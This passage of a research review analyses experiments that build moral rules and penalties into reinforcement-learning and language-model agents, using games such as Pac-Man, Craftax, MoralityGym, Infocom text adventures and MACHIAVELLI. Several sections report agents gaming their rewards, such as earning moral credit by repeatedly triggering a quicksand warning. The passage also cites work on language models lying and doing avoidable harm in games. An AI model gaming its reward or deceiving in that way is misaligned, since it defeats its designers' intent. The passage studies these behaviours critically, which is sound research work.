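Wu and Lin also tested two driving tasks, in which a car loses 20 points for a move that risks a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. When the moral aim was to avoid injured cats on the road, the car hit far fewer cats with no significant loss of reward. When the aim was to pick up confused elderly people who had wandered into traffic, the car scored slightly worse. This is probably because a duty to help leaves fewer ways to comply than a ban does. The car can avoid a cat by being in any other lane, but it can reach a person only by entering that person's lane.

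The simulation also counts driving through an elderly person's position as a rescue, while in the other task driving through a cat's position counts as running it over. The physics is the same in both cases, so the moral content comes entirely from how the simulated drivers behave.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) taught Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. In their version of the game, Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step, and 500 if a ghost catches it. Two capsules each frighten the ghosts for 40 frames, during which Pac-Man can eat ghosts for 200 points each.

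The researchers first trained a Pac-Man agent with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten. They recorded 100 of its games, replacing 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the recordings, and trained a second agent on it. The second agent averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. An agent trained on the ordinary game rewards averaged 1,675.86 points, so keeping the rule lowered the score by about 24%.

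A perfect player would lose a larger share of its score by not eating ghosts. The maximum score in this maze is 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating ghosts, which is 37% lower. The ghost-eating agent reached only 77% of its maximum, while the other agent reached 93%. Chasing ghosts is probably harder to learn than collecting dots, so an imperfect player loses less by leaving the ghosts alone.

Noothigattu and colleagues then combined the two policies. At every step, an "orchestrator" chooses which policy Pac-Man follows, and it learns to choose by maximising

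$$(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{game}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{inferred}}$$

where each term also includes the rewards that the corresponding policy expects later. The designer sets $\lambda$ by hand. At 0.215 or below, Pac-Man ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. This is the same kind of jump as at the guard robot's critical weight. Once rescaled, the inferred reward for eating a ghost is about −930, so on immediate rewards alone eating one stops paying when $930\lambda$ exceeds $200(1-\lambda)$, at a $\lambda$ of about 0.18. The expected later rewards presumably account for the rest.

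Above the tipping point, the combination sensibly made Pac-Man cautious only when it could break the rule. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter paper by the same group, describes how Pac-Man follows the point-scoring policy until it eats a capsule, then switches to the ghost-sparing policy until the ghosts recover.

The ghosts spend most of the game trying to kill Pac-Man, but it can eat them only while they are frightened and harmless. The rule against eating them therefore never requires it to spare a ghost that is about to kill it. Eating a ghost also gives little protection, since the ghost returns to the centre of the maze and becomes dangerous again. The rule-keeping agent lost 407 points, about what it would have earned by eating two ghosts. Those points are a missed bonus, so they don't show how many points an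 agent would lose by leaving an attacker unharmed.

### When helping gets more expensive

An agent that follows a rule when doing so requires little sacrifice may drop it when the sacrifice grows. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) designed a test for this in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, based on animal experiments in which researchers keep raising the effort needed for a reward until the animal gives up.

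In their world, a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent can reach only the shrubs, fumbles 70% of its attempts, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short agent has failed to get and dropping it for the short agent to eat. The researchers widened a desert between the yellow fruit and the red so that the tall agent had to walk longer without eating if it helped.

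The tall agent's reward includes a penalty for being better off than its partner:

$$r' = r - \beta \max(A_{\text{tall}} - A_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here $r$ is the fruit the agent eats, $A$ is a running total of each agent's recent rewards, and $\beta$ is a hand-set moral weight. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 squares wide, then tested them on deserts up to 20 wide. The agent with the largest weight consistently helped more than the middle one as the desert grew. The agent with the smallest weight stopped helping once helping required any extra sacrifice.

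This roughly matches what the critical weight predicts, since an agent that gives its partner any finite weight will stop helping once helping loses it enough task reward. So the test seems to measure how much weight the designer gave the partner, and it is less clear whether it shows anything about the agent's reasons.

Mao and colleagues say a morally motivated agent should keep helping even when that requires a greater sacrifice, but should give up morally neutral activities when they require one, because an agent that persisted at everything might just be inflexible. They didn't test the agents on neutral activities, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also doubt that these agents would behave differently if the short agent were gone.

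The formula also has a loophole, since the tall agent can close the gap by eating less. The running total shrinks by only 2.5% per step, so a fruit eaten while ahead adds to the penalty for many steps. If the agent stays ahead and later rewards are not discounted, the penalties from one fruit add up to about 40 times $\beta$. Even at the smallest weight, the agent loses 10 points for the 1 point it earns. An agent that responded by not eating at all would record no acts of helping, so a count of those acts would not distinguish it from an agent that ate everything itself.

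### Three rules in Craftax

Craftax is a much richer world, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive on maps that the game generates afresh. Singh and colleagues trained agents there under the three rules described earlier, which protect harmless creatures, limit the cutting of wood, and restrict force against hostile creatures. Each violation triggers a penalty of 10 points. They compared four ways of using it:

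- The agent simply receives the penalty, with or without an early end to the episode.
- The designer multiplies the penalty by a fixed weight between 0.1 and 10, so that a violation costs between 1 and 100 points.
- A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training to keep average violations under a limit, the tightest being one violation per two episodes.
- A per-episode budget gives the agent credit for its game score only while the violations in that episode stay within a set number.

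They trained 183 agents for a billion steps each, with three random seeds for every setting. They then tested all the agents in a version of the game where violations had no consequences but a detector counted each one, running about 2,400 episodes per setting.

An agent with no rule scored 37.05 on average. It killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes and, where the wood limit applied, exceeded it by about five units. Singh and colleagues chose these two rules because breaking them earns points.

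With three of the four methods, agents that had learned to kill almost no harmless creatures scored between 30.9 and 31.9, a loss of about 16%. Agents trained with the fourth, the Lagrangian method, never had a limit close to zero, and the strictest of them lost 2.7 points. The rule lowers scores because animals are easy food. A player can survive harmlessly by growing and eating plants, but evidently scores lower that way.

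The details of the penalty had surprisingly little effect on the score. Scores fell between 31.5 and 31.9 whether the episode ended at the first kill, ended at the fourth, or continued. Agents with the largest fixed penalties, up to 100 points a kill, scored 30.9 to 31.0. In theory, a penalty that large can teach an unskilled agent to do nothing, but these agents lost at most one more point than those with a penalty of 10. Most of the drop in score comes from giving up the meat.

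Allowing one kill per episode recovered about half of the loss, raising the score to 34.2. Allowing two or four kills brought no further gain, with scores of 34.0 and 33.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that the temptation is concentrated in the first kill, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for the agent that had no rule. That agent killed about 2.4 creatures per episode, based on the published rate per step and an average episode of roughly 330 steps. This would usually fit within a budget of four, yet the agent scored almost 4 points more than the one allowed four kills. Some of the gap may come from the training method, which relies on an approximation that the researchers estimate can shift scores by as much as 3 or 4 points.

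### What an average hides

An average can hide bad episodes, as with the guard that tossed a coin for each intruder. An agent that kills one creature in every second episode and an agent that kills five in every tenth both average half a creature per episode. In the worst tenth of their episodes, though, the first agent kills one creature per episode and the second kills five.

A method that is good at preventing bad episodes can't stand out on a chart of average score against average violations, because both averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Some fixed penalty weight can match any point on the best achievable curve. Singh and colleagues say that if a method had seemed to beat the curve, they would have suspected that they had tuned the other methods badly.

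So they looked at the worst tenth of episodes, choosing agents with similar scores under the rule against killing.

| Training | Game score | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with two or more kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian, limit of 0.5 on average | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Fixed penalty of 1 point per kill | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

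The first and last rows differ because the two agents are penalized differently for a second kill. Both agents lose 1 point for the first kill of an episode, which is less than the kill is usually worth, so both often kill once. For the second kill, the fixed-penalty agent loses 1 point again, but the budget agent loses nearly all its credit for the episode.

The budget agent also sees its own running totals of score and violations, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check this, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents with an ordinary fixed penalty. These agents averaged 1.12 kills in their worst tenth at a score of 32.5, while agents without the extra information averaged a similar 1.18 at a score of 32.9. The budget agent's advantage therefore seems to come from its reward.

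Singh and colleagues say the comparison in the table favors the fixed-penalty agent because it has the highest score. But the comparison also puts that agent at a disadvantage, because its setting trades more kills for a higher score. It averages about one kill per episode, while the others average about one every two episodes. Some of the gap between 1.04 and 2.20 therefore reflects the more permissive setting. The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer because the scores and average kills nearly match. That difference is statistically significant but small, at 1.04 against 1.14.

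The difference was much larger for the wood-cutting rule. Both agents scored about 34.5, but in their worst tenth of episodes the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent 3.73. The budget agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. This test also had problems. One training run collapsed, and the penalty for a violation within the budget nearly equalled the reward for committing it, so agents had little reason to use their allowance.

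The budget didn't lower the average score in these experiments, so a designer who cares about the worst episodes has little reason to limit only the average.

### Force against attackers

In Craftax, the Proportional Force rule forbids killing hostile creatures from more than five tiles away. It is the closest published test of a rule about sparing someone who poses a threat. But agents with no moral training broke it only about once in 220 episodes, and they killed harmless creatures about 500 times as often. Singh and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their benchmark.

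The likely reason is that most fights happen at close range. A player with a sword has to stand next to its target, and hostile creatures usually approach the player. If so, a threshold of five tiles permits nearly every kill that would be useful to an agent. A threshold of one tile would prohibit more of these kills, but it would also count more self-defence against archers as a violation.

Agents trained under this rule with the strict per-episode formula scored 36.7, which is within the margin of error of the 37.05 that agents scored without a rule. They lost no measurable performance because breaking the rule would have gained them almost nothing, so the result isn't evidence that restraint towards attackers generally leaves performance unchanged.

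The Proportional Force rule did reveal a weakness in another technique that Singh and colleagues tried alongside their hand-written formula. They fitted a small neural network to pairs of past episodes, which they had labelled using their own criterion for which episode was better. No episode in the collection contained more than one violation of Proportional Force, so the network had no examples of anything worse. At a game score of 40, it rated an episode with three violations higher (−21.9) than an episode with one (−26.2). Agents trained on the network's ratings lost about 1.5 points and were no safer. The hand-written formula avoids this error because it subtracts more for every further violation, even when the past episodes include no such case.

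A better test would need a situation where the agent benefits from striking first. For example, a hostile creature might guard something valuable, and the agent could kill it, drive it off or slip past. The detector would have to record whether the creature was attacking or about to attack, rather than its distance from the agent. Before training anything, the researchers could run an agent without the rule and count how often it strikes first. They would need a different situation if the count were close to zero.

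### Ordered norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* covers conflicts between rules, which don't arise in the Craftax experiments because each agent trains under only one rule. Its 98 scenarios are based on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. A robot on a grid has to reach a goal square, and on the way it can push bystanders onto the track or pull levers that redirect trolleys.

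The benchmark measures task performance and moral behavior separately. The task reward covers reaching the goal quickly and avoiding harm to the robot, but not harm to others. The moral cost records which norms the robot has broken, and researchers can use it in training or only for evaluation.

The norms form a ranked list, which the researchers call a morality chain. To grade a policy, they score it from 0 to 1 on each norm and take a weighted average. The lowest norm has weight 1, and each higher norm gets

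$$w_{\text{next}} = \frac{(\text{sum of all lower weights}) + 1}{b}$$

where $b$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. With $b = 0.01$, the weights of three norms are 1, 200 and 20,200. An improvement of one hundredth on a higher norm then outweighs anything that can happen on the norms below it. This is a weighted sum that imitates a strict ordering, and it works because the designer has said which differences are too small to matter.

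One scenario shows what the ranking does. A trolley is about to kill five people. The robot can let it, flip a switch so that it kills three others, or push one bystander in front of it, which kills the bystander and saves everyone else. The two norms are to avoid causing harm in person and to minimise deaths. Working through the formula gives these scores:

| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
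|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The best choice depends on the order of the norms, as it should. But under the first ordering, the scores for five deaths and for three differ by only 0.002. A high score therefore shows that the robot kept the top norm, but gives very little information about whether it kept the others.

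The researchers tested four learning methods and a randomly acting robot on 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. All four methods build on standard ways of improving a policy in small steps. One trains on the task reward alone, and another subtracts the moral cost, multiplied by a hand-set weight of 50, from that reward. The two constrained methods, a Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), set a limit of zero on the moral cost. CPO is designed to keep every policy update within that limit.

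| | Hand-set penalty | CPO | Lagrangian | Task reward only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, minimise harm | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Seven-way switch, minimise harm | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Standard push, avoid personal harm first | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Push, switch or sacrifice itself, avoid personal harm first | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |
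| Average of all 14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The hand-set penalty had the highest score in all 14 rows of the full results. The Lagrangian method did worse than acting at random in 13 of them, and on average it was barely better than ignoring morality.

In the scenario where the robot can push, switch or sacrifice itself, a robot that acts at random scores 0.955, presumably because it seldom manages to push anyone and the top norm is about pushing. A robot trained on the task reward alone scores 0.192. The robot with the hand-set penalty scores 0.996, a modest improvement on the random robot. The switch scenarios are more informative, because a robot has to act on purpose to do well in them.

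The Lagrangian agents behaved much like those with no moral term, which is strange. In many of these dilemmas somebody comes to harm whatever the robot does, so no policy can meet a limit of zero and the multiplier should keep rising until the moral term dominates the reward. The multiplier may not have risen far enough when training stopped, after at most a million steps, compared with a billion in Craftax. The researchers also ran the two constrained methods on different software from the hand-set penalty, mostly with default settings. A Lagrangian method worked well in Craftax, so these scores are probably better evidence about one untuned set-up than about the method in general.

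The comparison shows that a plain penalty of a well-chosen size can be hard to outperform. It doesn't show how much the penalty reduces task performance, because the published results include moral scores but not task returns. A robot could get a high moral score and never reach its goal. The only hint of a reduction comes from the scenarios with self-sacrifice, where agents with the hand-set penalty protected people almost perfectly but scored poorly on avoiding harm to themselves. Such harm normally cancels the reward for reaching the goal.

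## Experiments in text adventure games

In a text adventure game, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open door" or "take lamp". The stories include theft, lies, cruelty and murder, so researchers can test many more kinds of moral rule than they can in a maze or a survival game. The clearest claim that moral behaviour need not lower an agent's score also comes from experiments in these games.

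### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled the moral events in 25 games that Infocom made in the 1980s. Their annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, injury and theft score 2, and lying or trespassing scores 1. A label marks an act as bad even if something else might justify it, so killing an attacker should count as much as killing a bystander.

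The agent combines a small language model, GPT-2, which suggests commands, with a reinforcement learner, which estimates $Q(a)$, the future game points that each command $a$ will bring. The researchers added what they call an artificial conscience, a second language model trained on everyday moral judgements. It scores the immorality of each command, phrased as a short sentence such as "I take lamp.", and flags the command if the score is above a threshold. In an "oracle" version, the hand-made labels replaced this model.

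They tried two ways of using the flag. Reward shaping subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent does something immoral. Policy shaping instead lowers the estimate at the moment of choice:

$$Q'(a) = Q(a) - k \cdot [a \text{ is flagged}]$$

The bracket is 1 for a flagged command and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $k$ to 10, which amounts to a ban.

Agents were trained on each game from five starting points: the beginning, and the positions an expert's moves had reached 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way through. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns in an episode of up to 100 commands. Harm is the sum of the severity scores for everything bad the agent does to others.

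| Agent | Completion | Harm per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, choosing at random | 0.88% | 2.75 |
| Trained, no conscience | 3.68% | 3.13 |
| Reward shaping, language model | 3.68% | 2.15 |
| Policy shaping, language model | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| Reward shaping, true labels | 3.64% | 1.26 |
| Policy shaping, true labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| Expert walkthrough | 100% | 14.12 |

Policy shaping with the language model reduced harm by 39% and barely changed completion. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its table. With the true labels, harm fell by 96% and the agent lost about 4% of its score. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that an artificial conscience can steer agents towards moral behaviour without sacrificing performance.

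### A ban against a small penalty

Policy shaping outperforms reward shaping in the table, but the two methods used penalties of very different sizes. The agent picks commands at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. Policy shaping lowers $Q$ by 10, which makes a command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. Reward shaping uses a penalty of 0.5, which lowers $Q$ by about 0.5 and reduces the relative odds by only 39%. That penalty is also small next to the roughly 31 points that a trained agent earned in the game Zork I. Hendrycks and colleagues report no larger penalty, so their comparison is weak evidence about whether changing the reward is inherently less effective.

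In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) point out that reward shaping has the advantage of applying the penalty after the action, so the penalty can reflect the action's consequences. This would matter in their example from Zork I, where the player is up a tree, holding a bird's nest with a jewelled egg in it, and the command "drop nest" counts as a minor harm. A language model that reads only "I drop nest." has no information about the egg or the height.

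The threshold also mattered. In one variant, the researchers lowered every command's estimate in proportion to its immorality score, even when the score was low. Completion fell to 3.08%, and harm rose from 1.90 to 2.42. The language model was right only 63% of the time on a hard test of moral judgement, so its errors on harmless commands kept interfering with the agent's play, whereas a threshold leaves most commands unchanged.

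### How little the agents had to lose

The trained agent earned only 3.68% of the available points, so it had hardly learned to play. That was four times the score of an agent choosing at random, but harm rose only from 2.75 to 3.13. Most of the trained agent's harm therefore probably earned it no points. The timing also suggests this, because the agent earned most of its points near the start of an episode but did harm at a steady rate throughout. Banning harm that earns no points should barely lower the agent's score.

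Serious violence was also rare, so the experiment was mainly about petty offences. The worst category, which includes killing a person, contributed 0.054 of the 1.90 points of harm under policy shaping.

Finishing a game, however, can require immoral actions. The experts wrote their walkthroughs to reach the full score quickly, with few unnecessary immoral actions, yet the walkthroughs still average 14.12 points of harm, and 17.2% of their point-earning actions are immoral. In a bachelor's thesis, *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, Lubbers (2023) mentions one game in which the player has to kill a troll to get treasure. Since solving one puzzle often opens the way to the next, an agent that refused a single necessary killing could lose far more than the points for that killing.

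The later starting points only partly answer this objection. Starting from the 80% mark, the agent with true labels earned 4.27% of the remaining points and the agent without a conscience earned 4.31%. But the expert had already done whatever harm the first 80% required, and both agents got stuck after that.

Language models now get much further. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the same 25 games with the same harm labels. It allowed up to 500 commands and measured progress by milestones instead of points. GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way on its own, with a harm score of 17.2, and 70.0% of the way with the games' official hint booklets, with a harm score of 21.8.

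Phan and colleagues applied no moral rule, so these runs don't measure how much a rule would reduce progress. They do suggest that capable players still do a lot of avoidable harm. With the hints, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 made almost the same progress, 60.4% and 61.4%, but their harm scores were 17.2 and 31.4. An obvious next experiment would be to apply the 2021 ban to models like these, using the true labels, and measure how much progress they lose.

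### Counting the harm that comes later

Policy shaping evaluates one action at a time. Li and colleagues call this short-sighted, because a slightly immoral action may lead to much less harm later. Their example is being rude to someone to warn them of a mistake that could kill them.

Their agent learns a second estimate, $M$, which predicts future harm in the same way that $Q$ predicts future points. Training pushes it towards

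$$M(s_t, a_t) = c_t + \gamma\, M(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $c_t$ is 1 if the action there is immoral and 0 if not. (A murder and a trespass therefore cost the same.) A Lagrangian method then adjusts the weight $\lambda$ on this expected harm during training.

Li and colleagues trained on the true labels and published learning curves averaged over three runs, but no table of final scores. They compared agents with and without the constraint in three games. In Zork I and Witness, the unconstrained agent got further and did more harm. In Suspect, the constrained agent got equally far with less harm.

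It is unclear how much adjusting $\lambda$ contributed. $\lambda$ started at 5 or 10 and had a step size of 0.0001 for at most 15,000 steps, so it could move by a total of only about 1.5 times the average excess harm. It therefore probably acted much like a fixed penalty weight chosen by hand. The method was less sensitive than policy shaping to the choice between 5 and 10, but this may be due to its longer time horizon rather than to changes in $\lambda$. Letting the algorithm tune the step size as well reduced harm in Witness from both starting values, but in Moonmist only when $\lambda$ started at 10.

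The result for Witness conflicts with the earlier experiment, where a ban based on true labels did not reduce completion in that game (it went from 9.22% to 9.51%). Under that ban, the harm score in Witness was still 1.06, the highest of all 25 games. A possible explanation is that the agent often reached situations with no harmless option, where a ban on single actions couldn't help. An agent that looks ahead could avoid those situations, but it would then miss any points available there.

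### Two student studies from Delft

Two small studies at Delft University of Technology used the same games but replaced the single harm score with separate scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They are weak evidence, but both show how hand-set moral scores can go wrong.

Lubbers tried extreme weights in Suspect, using 100,000 to stand for infinity. Of four such agents, only the one that favoured moral acts and still counted game points made any progress. The other three got stuck in loops. An agent with no moral term completed about 7% of the game, while agents with a weight of 10 never completed more than 3%. That looks like a large drop in performance, but it comes from very few runs, and Lubbers mentions one run that reached only about 1%.

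In *Patronus*, Sagar (2026) trained agents on five games and had a language model assign the five scores. Agents that weighted the scores equally reached 6.29% completion, compared with 6.55% for agents with no moral term and 5.00% for the 2021 method with its language model. Their bad acts per point of completion fell by about two thirds. Agents with profiles based on surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives reached 6.43%, 6.35% and 5.82% completion, respectively.

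The agents could exploit a flaw in the labels. In the game Enchanter, a player who tries to enter a swamp gets a warning about quicksand, and the language model scored this warning as an act of care by the player. An agent could therefore earn moral credit by trying to enter the swamp repeatedly. The moderate agent did this most often and got the best care score. Sagar found the cause in the log files and warns that results from agents this weak may not hold for better players.

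### More to gain from harm

Pan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) to measure the trade-off between points and ethical behaviour. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of options and never has to guess which commands the game accepts, so learning to score is easier than in the Infocom games. Labels record killing, deception, theft and ten other kinds of violation. The label for killing applies whenever the player kills another character, even in self-defence.

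In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained and compared several agents on ten of these games. They report points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to an agent that chooses actions at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
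| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Language model (Llama 2) | 12.8 | 104 | 81 |
| Same model, told to be moral | 12.4 | 97 | 77 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

In these games, training to score raised violations by 62%, compared with 14% in the Infocom games. Some of this increase could come from longer playthroughs, which offer more occasions for harm. The pattern also varied greatly between games. The killing score averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190.

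Like policy shaping in Jiminy Cricket, the conscience in the third row penalizes options that a language model predicts to be harmful. It removed about a third of the violations and lowered the agent's score by 7%, a modest loss for an agent that had learned to profit from harm. The agent still killed about as often as the random one, so the 7% doesn't measure how many points it would lose by not killing at all.

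*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) cites MACHIAVELLI as evidence that language models such as GPT-4 tend to lie and behave unethically to get through these games. Telling Llama 2, a much weaker model, to be moral hardly lowered its score, but that score was only slightly above the random agent's to begin with.

The agent in the last row picks the least harmful action according to the true labels, apparently without regard to points. Its killing score is still 30. Mujtaba and colleagues note that in some scenes every option is a violation, and that some achievements require a violation.

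### Steering an agent after training

Training an agent again for every new rule takes hours per game. Mujtaba and colleagues instead take an agent trained only for points and change its choices while it plays. For each kind of violation, they train a classifier that estimates how likely an option is to involve it. They then mix two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{points}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{moral}}(a)$$

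The method chooses actions by combining the trained agent's output with that of a classifier, which favours options it labels harmless. The designer sets the classifier's weight, $\alpha$, by hand. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the classifier in effect determines one choice in five. The researchers also reversed the classifier to favour harm, to test how much control the method gives.

The next table shows both directions for killing. The points are averages over agents that each target a different kind of violation, because the published scores don't separate the agents.

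| $\alpha$ | Points, steering away from harm | Killing | Points, steering towards harm | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 162 | 29.7 | 162 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 104 | 19.3 | 117 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 90 | 17.1 | 128 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 | 15.6 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 74 | 14.4 | 144 |

Steering at $\alpha = 0.2$ lowered the score by about 10 points in either direction, and steering *towards* killing (the right half of the results) made the agent kill less than before. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from disturbing a trained policy, which pulls the agent back towards random play whatever the purpose of the disturbance. This casts doubt on Mujtaba and colleagues' interpretation of the left half as a Pareto front and as evidence of a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour.

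At $\alpha = 0.8$ the direction of steering makes a large difference to killing (74 against 144) but accounts for only 1.4 of the nearly 17 points lost. This figure is only a rough estimate of the loss due to the rule, because steering towards harm may lose points in its own way. It still suggests that the true loss is much smaller than it appears from the left half of the table.

The waste probably arises because the classifier still makes its share of the choices in scenes where nobody can be killed, with nothing useful to base them on. The killing classifier also raises many false alarms. It catches 94% of killings, but its published scores imply that only about one in nine of the options it flags is a killing. The conscience used in training avoids much of this problem because it acts only above a threshold. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the steered agents had almost the same violation score as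 the agent trained with a conscience (106), but they earned 19.2 points compared with its 27.7.

Steering can still reduce killing further than that conscience did. When the classifier makes every choice, the killing score falls to 50, but points fall to 11.9, the level of random play. Steering can also undo earlier moral training. When Mujtaba and colleagues took the agent trained with the conscience and steered it towards killing at $\alpha = 0.8$, its killing score rose from 102 to 163, about what it would have been without a conscience.

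Targeting one violation can also encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative. Mujtaba and colleagues describe a scene in which the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and supplies and leave him alive. A rule against killing is easy to follow here because the player can get the supplies without killing him, but a rule that also covered theft would forbid both options.

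### Which games make the rule expensive

Hendrycks and colleagues report the harm in the expert walkthrough for each Infocom game, which allows a rough test of what causes the loss in task performance. If the loss depends on how much harm progress requires, a strict ban should reduce performance most in the games with the most harmful walkthroughs. The table below compares the agent without a conscience with the agent that had a ban based on true labels.

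| Games | Completion, no conscience | Completion, with the ban | Games where the ban lowered completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with the most harm in the walkthrough | 3.50% | 2.85% | 9 |
| 13 with the least | 3.85% | 4.13% | 4 |

The overall loss of 4% combines a loss of about 18% in the first group with a small gain in the second. In Zork I, which has the second most harmful walkthrough, completion fell by half, from 5.32% to 2.57%. These differences are noisy because each combination of game and starting point seems to have had only one training run. In Zork III, completion rose from 12.19% to 15.47% under the ban, probably largely by chance. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the ban lowers completion where harm is needed but not elsewhere, and it appears even among agents that had barely started to play.

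Better players could move the two groups further apart. In Deadline, a detective story, the expert reaches the full score without harming others, so a perfect player could follow the rule without losing points. The walkthrough for Zork II has a harm score of 37.6. A clumsy agent in that game loses few points by following the rule, because it never gets far enough to need most of that harm, but a skilled one would repeatedly reach puzzles that it could solve only by breaking the rule.

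The effect on performance also depends on how broad the rule is. The Jiminy Cricket labels cover trespassing, lying and eavesdropping, which make up much of what an adventurer or a detective does. Killings are a small part of the total in both sets of games, so a rule against killing alone would leave most choices unaffected. Its effect on performance would depend on the few scenes where a character blocks the player's progress, and on whether the game's author wrote another way past.

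## Moral rewards in the training of language-model agents

Developers use reinforcement learning to finish training most language models, so they can write a moral rule into the reward much as they would for a game-playing agent. The state is the text the model has read so far, the action is the text it writes next, and a reward function, usually a second model that has learned people's preferences, scores the result. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote the reward by hand instead, so that anyone could read which values it contained. They had defined similar moral rewards in 2023 for simpler agents that used no language.

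### A penalty for betraying a partner

The agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same moment, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. Each round pays as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 points each | Agent 0, partner 4 |
| Agent defects | Agent 4, partner 0 | 1 point each |

Defecting earns the agent one extra point in that round whatever the partner does, but if both defect, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

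Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, and asked for the choice that would earn the most points. It called the moves "action1" and "action2", to keep the model from repeating what it had read about a famous game. In the main experiments the partner played tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's previous move. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of five rounds, with five random seeds for each of these rewards:

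| Reward | What the agent receives each round |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own points |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Its own points plus the partner's |
| Game plus deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for the same violation |

Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism judges it by the total welfare it produces. Under all four rewards, any answer other than the two permitted words scored −6, twice the penalty for a betrayal.

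The fourth reward is a weighted sum like the guard robot's, with a moral weight of 3. This is well above the critical weight for a single round, which is 1 because defecting gains 1 point in a round.

With the game reward, the agent learned to defect. With the deontological reward, it almost completely stopped defecting against partners who had just cooperated, and with the utilitarian reward it settled into mutual cooperation. The agent with the combined reward also followed the deontological rule, but overall it cooperated only about half the time.

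That cooperation rate of one half follows from the formula. Defecting gains 1 point and loses 3 if the partner has just cooperated, but gains 1 and loses nothing if the partner has just defected. The best policy in any single round is therefore to copy the partner's last move, which makes the agent a second tit-for-tat player. Each episode began from a random pair of previous moves. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating if they start from mutual cooperation, keep defecting if they start from mutual defection, and take turns defecting if they start from a mixed pair. Averaged over the possible starts, each player cooperates half the time.

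### Retaliation

The deontological rule penalizes the agent only for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, so the agent can retaliate without penalty against a partner who has just defected. Such a partner is the closest thing in this game to a threat actor. The utilitarian reward is stricter in this case, because cooperating raises the joint total by 2 points even when the partner defects.

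The agent trained on the deontological reward learned to prefer cooperation in general, which was more than the rule required, since either response to a defector scored 0. This may be because its partner played tit-for-tat. An agent that cooperates with such a partner soon sees only cooperation, so it gets little practice at responding to defection and has no reason to learn a separate response.

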